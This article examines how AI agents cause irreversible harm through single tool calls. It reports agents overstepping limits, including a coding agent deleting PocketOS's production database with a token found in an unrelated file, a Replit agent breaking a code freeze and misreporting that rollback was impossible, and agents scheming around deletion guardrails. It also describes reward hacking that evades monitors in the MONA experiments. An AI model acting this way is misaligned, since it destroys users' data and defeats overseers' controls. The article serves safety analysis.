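# Guarding against irreversible single-step harm from AI agents without long-term goals

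## What is an irreversible action by an AI agent?

An action by an AI agent is irreversible if nobody with the ability and authority to try can fully undo its effects. An agent here is an AI system that acts on its surroundings through software tools, whereas a chatbot only produces text for a person to read. Companies now let agents edit program code, query databases, send email and move money, and some of these operations cannot be undone. With a single command, an agent may wipe the only copy of a customer database, pay the wrong supplier or post a password on a public page. Retraining the agent afterwards does not restore the lost data. Much writing on AI safety concerns systems that might pursue their own aims over months or years, but an agent can cause this kind of harm without having any such aims.

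### How an agent acts

A present-day AI agent is built around a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The model cannot directly change a file or move money in a bank account. *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes how the model can act through other software. The programmer gives the model a task and a list of tools, and specifies the form of each tool's inputs. The model then produces a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies its inputs. A separate program reads the request, runs the operation and returns the result to the model as text. The model then makes another request or finishes.

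*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles a user's request for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The model requests a shell command that prints the file, and Codex runs the command on the user's computer and adds the file's contents to the conversation. One such turn can include hundreds of tool calls before the agent's final message. The shell tool can also delete files. Codex therefore tells the model at the outset which folders it may write to and when it must ask the user, and it runs the shell tool in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what commands can reach. Third-party tools that the user connects run outside that sandbox and must enforce their own limits.

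A program or a person can still refuse an action after the model requests it and before it is executed. A check at that point is called an action gate. Once the action has been executed, the only option left is to try to repair its effects. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) explains the limits of repair by separating the epistemic state from the world state. The epistemic state is the text of the conversation, which a program can always cut back to an earlier point. The world state is everything outside the conversation that the agent's tool calls have changed. If a program cuts the conversation back to just before the agent deleted a file, the deletion no longer appears in the model's context, but the file is still gone.

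How much an agent can change depends on its credentials and permissions. A credential is a secret, such as a password or an access token, that a service accepts as proof of identity. Permissions are the operations the service allows that identity to perform. The service usually cannot detect whether a person or an agent presented the token, so an agent with an administrator's token can do whatever the administrator can. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal case that began with a request for read-only access to billing data. The agent tried to obtain a role with full control of the cloud account, and an automated check stopped it.

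Software firms keep their production system, the live one that users depend on, separate from the test or staging copies where engineers try out changes. A command that is routine in a copy can wipe out customers' records in production, as happened at the software company PocketOS, and sometimes the two commands differ only in a name or an address. The usual protection is a backup, a copy of the data from an earlier moment. Restoring it erases any changes users have made since then, and it gives little protection against an agent whose credential can delete it.

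### What it takes to undo an action

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration. First, a full record of the earlier state must exist, in a version history or in a copy made before the action. Second, the actor must already be able to restore that state without another person's help. Third, no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log, which lists what happened in a system, can meet only the first condition.

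An agent that deletes a private file can reverse the deletion if it saved a copy beforehand, it has permission to write to the folder, and nobody outside has acted on the file's absence. Zhai and colleagues call an action *a* reversible if some action *a*⁻¹ exists such that doing *a* and then *a*⁻¹ leaves the world exactly as it was. Without a copy of the file, no such inverse exists and the deletion is irreversible. If only a system administrator holds a copy, the organisation can restore the file but the agent cannot. Waghmare and Sufi give this intermediate case its own level, "hard to recover", on a five-level scale.

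A payment to the wrong supplier is different, because money has left the account and an outsider has received it. If the supplier returns the money less a small fee, the earlier state is not fully restored, but the payer has lost no more than it was prepared to lose. Such an action is compensable, meaning that nobody can exactly undo it but someone can make good the harm within an accepted limit. The idea comes from database research of the 1980s, which broke long transactions into steps and paired each step with another that would offset it. Zhai and colleagues apply the idea to agents, and one of their examples is a ticket cancelled for a fee. They class a settled financial transaction as irreversible, as does *Task-State Governance* (2026), a paper on agents that operate ordinary software through its screens. A mistaken payment can therefore become harder to reverse as the hours pass,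 because the bank can stop it at first, but getting the money back later depends on the recipient's goodwill.

A leaked password fails the condition about outsiders. The owner can change the password to prevent further use and take down the page that showed it, but neither step removes what a stranger has already copied. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends that designers describe undo by its consequences rather than by the command, because reverting a file on one's own computer does not retract a software release that contained it.

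Authors sometimes classify the same action differently. Zhai and colleagues consider a sent email compensable, since the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi treat the deliberate delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can still delete the stored message. Each classification is reasonable for some emails, because a correction can fix a wrong meeting time but can't make a disclosed trade secret secret again. Reversing an action means restoring what mattered about the earlier state, and the tool's name seldom indicates what that was.

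An action's name may not tell us whether it can technically be undone. When Waghmare and Sufi closed and reopened browser tabs that held unsaved text in a plain text box, the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox restored the text, but Safari returned an empty box. They also found that restoring a file can cause damage. In their file tests, an agent edited a file, another writer then changed a different paragraph, and the experimenters restored the whole file from its saved copy. In all four versions of the test, this returned the file exactly to its original state but erased the other writer's work along with the agent's edit.

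### Reversibility and severity

Whether an action can be undone is a separate question from how much harm it does. A routine email can't be recalled once the customer has read it, but this is usually harmless. A hospital may lose its records for three hours and then restore them all from a backup, but patients may have suffered in the meantime. Waghmare and Sufi therefore do not treat their scale as a measure of severity, because even a compensable action can do serious harm before the compensation arrives.

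Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) assessed irreversibility and risk separately. The company had its Claude model classify 998,481 tool calls made by customers' agents. Claude judged 0.8% of the actions, or about 8,000, to be irreversible, and scored the risk of each call from 1 to 10. The paper's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer. Privacy rules kept staff from inspecting the underlying data, so the 0.8% figure depends on Claude's classifications and is best treated as a rough estimate.

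Anthropic's later study of its coding agent, published with the announcement about auto mode, used a 0-to-10 harm scale that combines severity and reversibility. A 10 means company-wide, irreversible harm, such as a leak of all the company's source code. Deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and overwriting a scratch file, which is fully reversible, scores 0. The combined score is convenient for ranking incidents, but it doesn't show whether the deleted rows were later restored from a backup, which matters most for judging whether recovery works.

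The vocabulary of reinforcement learning makes the separation exact. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Its standard model, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it, has these parts:

- The **state** *s* describes the situation at one moment.
- The **action** *a* is what the agent does in that state.
- A transition rule gives the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to each possible next state.
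- The **reward** *r* is a number that the agent receives for the step.
- The **discount factor** γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much later rewards count.

The agent's **policy** is its rule for choosing actions in each state. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) treats the text so far as a language model's state, the next word or word fragment as its action, and the model's probabilities as its policy. For an agent with tools, it is often more useful to count a whole tool call as one action and to include the files and accounts the agent can reach in the state.

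In these terms, an action is irreversible if no sequence of later actions leads back to the earlier state in the respects that matter. Reversibility therefore depends on the transitions, while the rewards reflect the severity of a harm only if the designer penalized it. For example, if a designer rewards an agent for freeing disk space and assigns no value to the files, the agent earns a positive reward for deleting the only copy of a thesis, even though it can't restore the thesis afterward.

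The discount factor enters when rewards arrive over time. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) gives the usual formula for the discounted return, the quantity that the agent tries to make as large as possible on average:

R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

With γ = 1, a loss counts in full no matter when it comes. With γ = 0.9, a loss of 100 points counts as about 35 points if it comes ten steps after the first reward, and about half a point if it comes fifty steps after. With γ = 0, only the first reward counts.

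### What counts as a catastrophe

When rewards are added up, a large enough gain can offset any finite loss. People reject that trade for some losses, which researchers call catastrophes. In 2016, the AI researcher Paul Christiano defined a catastrophe as an event that is unacceptable even if it happens only once. His example is a self-driving car that speeds up to 65 miles an hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. In his model, a system that causes one catastrophe has failed, regardless of how much reward it earned before.

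*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses "catastrophe" more widely, for any irreparable harm. Its examples range from autonomous weapons accidents and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure to a serious medical error, a crashed robotic vehicle or a discriminatory prison sentence. Christiano's definition depends instead on whether the harm can be tolerated, so the two definitions can disagree. A stock exchange might find even a one-day outage intolerable although its engineers could fix it completely, while an email with a spelling mistake can't be unsent but no one would call it a catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues add that their smaller examples are still unacceptable, which brings the definitions closer. But the word can still refer to harm to one patient or to a war, so a claim that a method avoids catastrophe is hard to interpret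 unless its author states the scale of harm.

Most of the evidence from deployed agents concerns lost data, which is near the bottom of that range. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample. But one group of calls, with an average risk score of 4.8, concerned moving containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in laboratories, though Anthropic could not rule out that these actions were simulated. Plaut and colleagues intend their theoretical results to cover loss of life, and have surgical robots and weapons in mind. Evidence about databases only partly applies to those settings, because much of what works for data depends on restoring a copy made beforehand, which is impossible after a death.

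### Why an agent takes a dangerous action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes the engineering of the action gate in its coding agent, lists four reasons an agent might do something dangerous: overeagerness, an honest mistake, planted instructions, and a goal of the model's own.

An overeager agent understands what the user wants but takes a step towards it that the user never authorised. In one case from Anthropic's internal log, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of a program's code. The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern, although the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. Another agent met a login error during a task and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. Anthropic considers such actions hard to catch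 because they look like ordinary problem-solving.

An agent makes an honest mistake when it misjudges how far its action reaches, for example by mistaking a shared resource for a test one or a colleague's branch for its own. Such mistakes can be hard to distinguish from overeagerness. When a user wrote "cancel my job", an agent looked through the jobs on a computing cluster, chose the one with the closest name and tried to delete it, which could be either. Anthropic attributes one deletion of remote branches to both a misinterpreted instruction and overeagerness, so any count of incidents by cause deserves some caution.

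In prompt injection, an attacker hides commands in a web page, a file or the output of a tool, and the agent follows them instead of the user's request. Harm could also come from a model pursuing a goal of its own, which Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see in practice. Anthropic later reviewed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. It found serious recklessness, meaning a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task, but no goal beyond the assigned task.

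The main subject here is overeager actions and honest mistakes, neither of which requires a long-term goal. Assessments of misalignment can omit them. Anthropic's April 2026 risk report, for example, explicitly excluded "honest mistakes" from the threats it examined. An earlier pilot report on the risks of Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, 2025) found strong reassurance against harms that would require long, reliable and undetected execution, but less against harms that could result from one-off actions.

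## Why can an agent with no long-term goals still cause lasting harm?

An agent that weighs only immediate results has little reason to scheme, so some researchers have proposed short planning horizons as a safety measure. But such an agent also has no reason to avoid damage that appears later. This matters more when a single command can do permanent damage, because people learn of the mistake only after the command has run.

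### The case for short horizons

A myopic agent chooses actions only by their immediate results, which corresponds to a discount factor γ of 0. It gives no weight to the future gains that motivate many of the strategies people fear from AI systems. For example, a system that values future rewards might give something up now by behaving well under observation so that people will later trust it with more freedom. It might also acquire permissions and computing power mainly for later use, or resist shutdown to keep earning rewards.

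The essay *Open Problems with Myopia* gives the example of a button that earns an agent 1 point in the current episode (one run of the task) but loses it 10 points in the next. A myopic agent, which considers only the current episode, presses the button, while an agent that looks ahead does not. The essay treats not pressing as a stand-in for deception, since both give up reward now for more reward later. A designer would therefore want an agent that reliably presses the button.

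Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) prove a related result in *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper on training with short horizons. They say an agent has an incentive to control something if it could score higher by controlling it directly. An agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning has this incentive for every later state and reward in its task, while their short-horizon agent has it only for the state and rewards that its present action produces. The short-horizon agent therefore gains nothing by setting up a later trick.

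Short-horizon faults may also be easier to find. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which describes Google DeepMind's plans for very capable systems, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) judge that misalignment is easier to identify and address when the system has no long-horizon goal. One of their examples is a chatbot that praises an argument when the user likes it and criticises the same argument when the user doesn't, a fault anyone can expose by asking about the argument twice, with a different opinion each time.

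Having no long-term goals doesn't fully protect even against deception. Suppose the agent with the button believes that its predecessor reasoned exactly as it does. If it presses, it can infer that its predecessor also pressed and left it a 10-point loss, for a total of −9. If it refrains, it can expect a total of 0. It therefore refrains, although it cares only about the current episode. In another version from *Open Problems with Myopia*, the 10-point loss falls on everyone after the thousandth time step, and an agent unsure of its place in the sequence refrains if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is past that point. The essay also distinguishes myopic training from myopic thinking. Training on immediate rewards doesn't guarantee a model that reasons only about the present, much as language models trained to predict one word at a time can write coherent paragraphs.

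### A cost that arrives one step later

An agent might have to install a new version of a service and find an old storage volume, a virtual disk in a cloud account, in the way. It earns 1 point if it deletes the volume and proceeds with the installation, and 0 if it stops to ask the user. There is a 0.01 probability that the volume holds data customers are using, in which case deleting it carries a penalty of 1,000 points. The penalty comes one step later, when the service tries to read its data.

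The expected loss is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, so the two choices compare as follows:

value of deleting = 1 − 10γ

value of asking = 0

At γ = 0 the agent deletes, because 1 is more than 0. At γ = 0.99 deleting is worth 1 − 9.9 = −8.9, and the agent asks. The choice switches at γ = 0.1, so even a small weight on the next step would save the volume. At γ = 0 the agent deletes the customers' data without aiming to destroy anything, because its calculation gives the data no weight.

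Few deployed agents are this short-sighted within a task. A coding agent, for example, may make hundreds of tool calls to reach one result. But the reward can still miss harm that appears after the task ends. If a grader scores the agent as soon as the new version runs, and a customer notices the missing data a week later, the loss isn't counted in any reward, whatever the value of the discount factor γ.

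Looking further ahead also helps only if the agent estimates the odds correctly. Suppose the volume's name contains the word "test" and the agent puts the chance that it is live at 1 in 10,000. The expected loss falls to 0.1, deletion is worth about 0.9 even at γ = 0.99, and the agent deletes. At that discount factor, it asks only when its estimate exceeds roughly 1 in 1,000. If the true chance is 1 in 100, the far-sighted agent deletes by mistake, and the result is the same as when a myopic agent deletes because it is indifferent to later losses.

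*Open Problems with Myopia* gives a more extreme example of incompetence. An agent that tries to imitate people sees someone buy paperclips, concludes that people tend to acquire paperclips, and converts the universe into them. It was trying to do what a person would do but misjudged what that was. The essay describes myopia as something that may help with an agent's intentions but isn't expected to help with its competence.

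A designer could instead subtract the expected loss from the reward for the deletion itself, which is the idea behind side-effect penalties. The deletion would then score 1 − 10 = −9, so even a myopic agent would ask first. But to set the penalty, the designer would need to know in advance roughly what the agent didn't know.

### When correction comes too late

Machine learning usually deals with mistakes after they happen: people notice bad behaviour, collect examples of it and retrain the model. According to Paul Christiano, this is enough in a low-stakes setting, where no small number of decisions matters much. People then need to care only about average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect data and retrain. When circumstances change, the model may do badly for a while before it adapts, but the total harm is small because each decision does little harm.

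His formal version uses three quantities:

- **ρ** is the most that one decision can cost, measured as the largest difference in expected outcome between two choices if the system decides well ever after.
- **k** is the delay, counted in decisions, before retraining can take account of a mistake.
- **T** is the total number of decisions.

The target is a total loss within O(ρk√T) of what a well-aligned model would achieve, where O means "up to a constant factor". Since √T grows more slowly than T, the average loss per decision shrinks as the system makes more decisions. Christiano gets the formula by adding up the shortfall at each decision and applying a standard guarantee from online learning, the study of systems that learn while they act. The guarantee strictly applies only to models simpler than neural networks, but he expects, on informal grounds, that something similar holds for neural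 networks. He also assumes, for the sake of argument, that the training signal correctly measures the value of each choice.

Take the constant as 1, let the agent make 10,000 decisions, and suppose 1,000,000 points are at stake in all.

| Most one decision can cost (ρ) | Delay before retraining (k) | Bound on total loss (ρk√T) | Share of everything at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
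| 10,000 | 10 | 10,000,000 | ten times the total |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 | all of it |

The bound is useful when no single decision can lose much. When each decision can lose 10,000 points, the bound is ten times the most the agent could lose, so it guarantees nothing, though the agent might still do well. Retraining more often doesn't fix this, because even an agent retrained after every decision could lose everything without exceeding the bound. Lowering ρ would make the bound useful again, and engineers can do that with backups and narrower permissions.

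Neither retraining an agent nor switching it off can restore a volume it has already deleted. A myopic agent won't resist being switched off, which would be a great advantage over a system that did, but an operator who switches it off after a command has finished can prevent only later commands.

Farquhar and colleagues call the cycle of noticing and fixing bad behaviour "patching" and list its assumptions. Someone must recognise the behaviour, the designers must have a fix that doesn't break the agent, they must be able to turn the agent off and replace it, and all this must happen before any high-stakes damage. In January 2025 they considered the last assumption reasonable for current systems but doubtful for future ones in critical processes. It is already less reasonable for an agent that holds an administrator's credential for a production system, because the damage may take only seconds.

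### Supplying foresight through approval

MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) is meant to keep the safety of a short horizon while avoiding short-sighted behavior. It targets reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would reject if they understood it. Farquhar and colleagues focus on hacks that need at least two steps working together, which are often harder to spot than a single bad action.

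An overseer, who may be a person or another model, looks at each action and estimates how much it will help later on. The agent then learns to choose the action *a* in state *s* that maximises

immediate reward(*s*, *a*) + approval(*s*, *a*).

Unlike in ordinary reinforcement learning, rewards from later steps never reinforce earlier ones. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks worthwhile to the overseer.

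The researchers compared the two kinds of training in three small test settings. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then code to pass them. A grader rewarded valid and correct tests but ignored how much of the problem they covered. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests, and its code scored well on them but badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA model earned less measured reward but wrote better code.

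The second setting involved loan applications. The model rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality and then decided from the rewritten text alone, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the constructed data, nationality always predicted the correct answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. The ordinarily trained model learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than those of a Welsh applicant with identical figures, and the monitor did not detect this. When the researchers swapped the nationality labels, this model's score fell sharply, but the MONA model's did not.

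The third was a grid on which an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. An agent with a long enough horizon learned to block the camera with one box and then push both boxes in for double the reward. An agent with a one-step horizon and good approval pushed in only one box, as intended.

Whether MONA prevents reward hacking depends on where the approval comes from. In the loan task, the researchers also tried basing approval on results: a frozen copy of the model made the final decision, and they scored that decision. Hacking returned, because the agent learned to sway the frozen copy through the tone of its summary. Approval therefore has to reflect whether a step seems good before its results are known. This can reduce performance, since an overseer may reject an excellent move that nobody understands yet, and the researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems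 of the time.

Realistic overseers may be hard to build. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) revisits the grid with the camera. In the original experiment's published data, the agent hacked in 91.5% of cases under ordinary training and in none under MONA with a perfect overseer. Heath replaced the perfect overseer with simple classifiers trained to predict good and bad behaviour. The best run again showed no hacking, but the agent did what was intended only 11.9% of the time, against 99.9% with the perfect overseer. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. These were also short pilot runs, mostly one per configuration.

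MONA's short horizon does little to prevent harm from irreversible single actions, and is less useful here than MONA's other half. Farquhar and colleagues say explicitly that it cannot stop a hack that fits into one step. They advise keeping each step safely smaller than the agent would need to cause an unacceptably dangerous effect. An engineer can split the writing of a program into small steps, but a delete command is already a single step, and its danger depends on what it deletes.

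The approval half is more promising. An overseer who suspects that the volume is live can mark the deletion down by 10 points before anyone carries it out, so in principle the agent can learn from the case without a real loss. But how well this works depends on what the overseer knows, and Farquhar and colleagues note that a MONA agent still has an incentive to influence whoever gives approval. It could earn approval by making a deletion sound safer than it is.

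### Single actions or long sequences?

*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025), a position paper on extinction and irreversible global catastrophe, instead locates the danger in long sequences of actions. On this argument, people design the list of actions an agent can take, so they can leave out inherently dangerous ones, such as launching a nuclear weapon. Each remaining action is then harmless when taken alone under normal conditions, and a combination of a few is probably not much worse. But nobody can be sure about thousands or millions of actions that an agent has optimised together, because they may gradually push the world into a state where an ordinarily safe action does great harm.

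Osogami therefore proposes to regulate how many actions agents may take without human involvement. Once there is good evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions carry very low risk, regulators would allow sequences of T. The rule is practical because an agent's actions are easy to count, while the full state of the world is impossible to observe.

The argument is persuasive for extinction, which is hard to cause with one ordinary tool call. It works less well for smaller harms because of the phrase "under normal states". Osogami concedes that whether an action is acceptable often depends on when, where and to whom an agent applies it. The command that safely deletes a test copy of a volume would be ruinous if run on the live one, and a limit on the number of steps wouldn't prevent that. Designers also can't easily remove every dangerous action from the list. Farquhar and colleagues mention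 barring a computer-using agent from fully deleting files, but warn that there are usually many ways to get the same result. An agent without a delete command might overwrite the file with an empty one. By Osogami's standard, an agent is unfit for deployment if its possible actions are too open-ended to check individually, and a shell tool that accepts any command comes close to that description.

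Sequences of actions still matter for ordinary agents. *JANUS* (2026) describes a guard model that learns to predict delayed risks from the first part of an agent's run and to step in before an unsafe action. Across four sets of safety tests, attacks succeeded less often with the guard, and the agents could still do their normal work. The warning signs were spread over the run, but the guard still had to block a particular action to prevent the harm.

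Long runs also make errors less predictable. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) gave models the same question or task repeatedly, usually at least 30 times, and split their errors into bias and variance. Bias is the part that repeats across attempts, as it would if a model steadily pursued the wrong goal, and variance is the part that changes. Variance made up a larger share of the errors when models reasoned or acted for longer. Even on the same programming task, attempts with more actions than the median had less consistent errors than shorter attempts, although their success rates were similar. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy.

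Hägele and colleagues expect AI to cause occasional "industrial accidents" more often than it steadily pursues a wrong goal. They tested models from 2025, mostly on tasks with one correct answer, so the forecast goes well beyond what they measured. If the forecast is right, a long run is dangerous partly because it gives the agent more chances to make a single harmful mistake, even if no plan connects its actions.

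Harm can also build up through steps too small to notice. Christiano warned against treating low stakes as safe. He imagined a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of days and happens in tiny pieces. If people there could not understand what their AI systems were doing, things could still get steadily worse through changes that each looked harmless. Backups and spending limits would not help much, because they restrict the size of each loss but would not stop small losses from adding up in the same direction.

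### Is accidental harm easier to guard against?

There is a good case that accidental harm is easier to guard against than harm from a scheming agent. Shah and colleagues define a mistake as a short series of outputs that causes harm the AI system did not know about, such as when an agent running a power grid overloads a line because nobody told it the line needed maintenance. With no adversary involved, they argue, testing and other standard safety engineering can work as well on AI mistakes as on human ones. An agent that deletes the wrong volume by accident doesn't disguise the command or wait until nobody is watching, so a check that reads the command before it runs only has to understand it, without having to outwit the agent.

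They go further and consider severe harm from mistakes relatively implausible, with military uses and the invention of dangerous technologies as the most likely exceptions. By severe harm they mean harm to humanity as a whole, so a company losing all its records would fall far below their threshold. They also assume that certain precautions are already in place. For instance, they reason that defences built to withstand attackers should be enough to stop mistakes. This is plausible unless the agent is already inside those defences, as it is when it holds a valid administrator's token.

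Accidents are hard to catch by questioning the agent, because it cannot reveal what it doesn't know. One of the main ideas in Shah and colleagues' plan is informed oversight, in which people learn everything the system knew when it chose an action and then decide whether they endorse it. They acknowledge that this fails for accidental side effects, since the reason for the harm lies in the world and not in the system. A reviewer who asks the agent about the volume may get a sincere but mistaken assurance that it is a test copy, so somebody has to inspect the volume itself to catch the error.

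Inconsistent errors are also hard to test for. An agent may ask before deleting in 29 trials and delete without asking in the thirtieth. Hägele and colleagues observe that another attempt often fixes such a failure. That helps when the failure is a wrong answer to an exam question, but trying again can't restore a deleted storage volume.

Agents with only short-term goals can also cause harm covertly. According to *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of incidents outside the laboratory, coding agents have schemed to get around guardrails against deleting files so that they could complete their tasks, and important files were lost. This behaviour doesn't require a goal beyond the task. In the volume example, a myopic agent that meets a block earns 0 if it stops and 1 if it finds another way to delete, so it has an immediate reason to look for one. A block therefore offers little protection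 if the agent has permission to remove it, even when the agent has no long-term goals.

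## What lasting damage have deployed agents done?

Most of the well-documented damage is lost data. The most fully documented case is that of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the company's production database with a single request to Railway, the cloud provider that hosted the database. PocketOS's founder and Railway have both described what happened. Each had reason to shift some of the blame, so the points they agree on are probably accurate.

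### The PocketOS deletion

Crane, the founder, gave his side in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a long post he published the next day. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it ran into a credential mismatch. It set out to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It looked for an access token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains.

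The agent then sent Railway a single request containing the token, the instruction "volumeDelete" and the volume's identifier. Railway's API, the interface through which programs control its service, carried out the request in nine seconds without requiring confirmation. The volume held the production database, and its backups seemed to be gone too. The newest copy Crane could find was three months old.

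A different design could have changed the outcome at six points:

| What happened | What would have changed it |
|---|---|
| An agent working in staging chose to delete a volume | A session confined to staging could not have reached production |
| It read a token from an unrelated file | A sandbox that hid the file would have left the agent without a credential |
| The token worked across the whole account | A token limited to staging would have failed on the production volume |
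| Railway's API asked for no confirmation | A request for approval sent to a person's phone would have held the deletion up |
| The deletion took effect at once | A 48-hour delay would have let Crane cancel it |
| The backups disappeared with the volume | Crane could have restored a recent copy from separate storage himself |

Railway already delayed volume deletions made by hand in its dashboard, giving users 48 hours to undo them, but the older API route that the agent used had no such delay. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced on 1 May that deletions through the API now wait 48 hours as well.

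Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's access could have been limited. Crane wrote that every Railway token was in effect an administrator's token. Abdelwahab wrote in Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that a user could limit a token to one project or one environment within it. But Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make this choice obvious, and Crane's token had the widest scope available. Both may be largely right. The narrower options Abdelwahab lists limit where a token works, not which operations it allows, except for a login method meant for third-party apps. So Crane probably had no simple way to make a token that could only manage domains.

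### How much PocketOS recovered

Reports of the loss differ mainly because they date from different days. On Saturday 25 April, Crane posted that he had restored the three-month-old backup and that, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, records a 30-hour outage and "significant data loss", which matches that post.

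On Sunday Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said the restoration took 30 minutes once they were in touch, according to the ABC News report *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026). Abdelwahab wrote that the customer was back "with all their data", and *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) said the recovery appeared complete.

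PocketOS seems to have recovered everything about two days after the deletion. Crane had waited 30 hours when he wrote his post, and the repair took 30 minutes once Cooper dealt with it. Railway kept off-site copies in case a data centre failed, and the agent's deletion did not destroy them. Abdelwahab says the deletion had also made the ordinary backups look unavailable on the customer's screen.

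Strictly speaking, the deletion was reversible, because Railway was able and authorised to undo it. It fits the level that Waghmare and Sufi call "hard to recover", since neither the agent nor PocketOS could undo it alone. But nobody could undo the disruption to the rental firms that Saturday. Customers arrived to collect cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

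Customers could not have counted on this recovery. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer lost a volume and asked for any surviving copy. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. If Railway's off-site copies also covered that volume, the company may have turned away a customer whose data it could have restored.

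### Other lost databases and files

A similar deletion in July 2025 turned out to be reversible. Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with the agent of Replit, an online programming service. He had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing without his permission. The agent nevertheless ran a command that altered the database's structure, and records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies disappeared. It had direct access to the production database because Replit did not yet keep a separate one for development. The agent told Lemkin that he couldn't roll the database back, but he tried and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed the deletion, so this case too rests on statements from both sides. He also announced that Replit would separate development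 and production databases. A July 2026 case involving Claude Opus 5 also resulted from a mix-up between live and test databases.

That same month, several developers reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's newest flagship model, had deleted their files through Codex. Matt Shumer, who runs the AI company OthersideAI, said it had removed almost everything on his Mac. According to *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026), a commentator's review of the reports, Shumer had given the agent a cleanup task in full-access mode, which lets it run commands without a sandbox.

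Willison (2026) reproduces the explanation from Thibault Sottiaux, who leads work on Codex at OpenAI. On Mac and Linux, the variable HOME holds the location of the user's personal folder, and a command can refer to that folder as `$HOME`. The model tried to set HOME to the location of a temporary folder, then mistakenly deleted the real home folder. This mistake is easy to make because a new value set in one shell session doesn't carry over to a separate one, where `rm -rf "$HOME"` still deletes the user's own folder and everything in it. Sottiaux wrote that OpenAI had investigated "a handful of reports" and that this was the most common pattern. It occurred in full-access mode, with both the sandbox and the automated reviewer of risky commands switched off.

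This account fits Shumer's loss better than that of Bruno Lemos, a developer who lost a production database. Vaughan attributes Lemos's loss to "destructive integration tests" that the model decided to run, which a wrongly set home folder wouldn't by itself cause. A third developer, Joey Kudish, had backups, according to the Ukrainian-language report *Нова флагманська модель OpenAI самостійно видаляє файли* (Сизов, 2026). But The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* mentions two developers who complained of irreversible losses.

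OpenAI had warned before releasing the model that it could take destructive steps. On 16 July the company responded by releasing a version of Codex that recognised more forms of the forced-deletion command, as Vaughan describes. It also said it would steer users towards safer permission settings. *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models*, a brief unsigned summary in Daily News, reports that by August OpenAI had told Codex not to reuse system variables such as HOME, strengthened its automated checks on deletions and trained the model further against destructive behaviour.

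Anthropic's models have also deleted home folders, and the problem predates GPT-5.6. Docker, which sells software for isolating programs and so has an interest in such stories, describes a November 2025 report about Claude Code. The agent had accidentally created a folder named `~` and later tried to remove it with `rm -rf ~`. The shell reads an unquoted tilde as the user's home folder, so the command deleted that instead. In August 2026 a developer lost a 700 GB home folder while testing protections against deletion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*. The article attributes the loss to a collision between variables and suggests that an automatic switch to an older model may have contributed.

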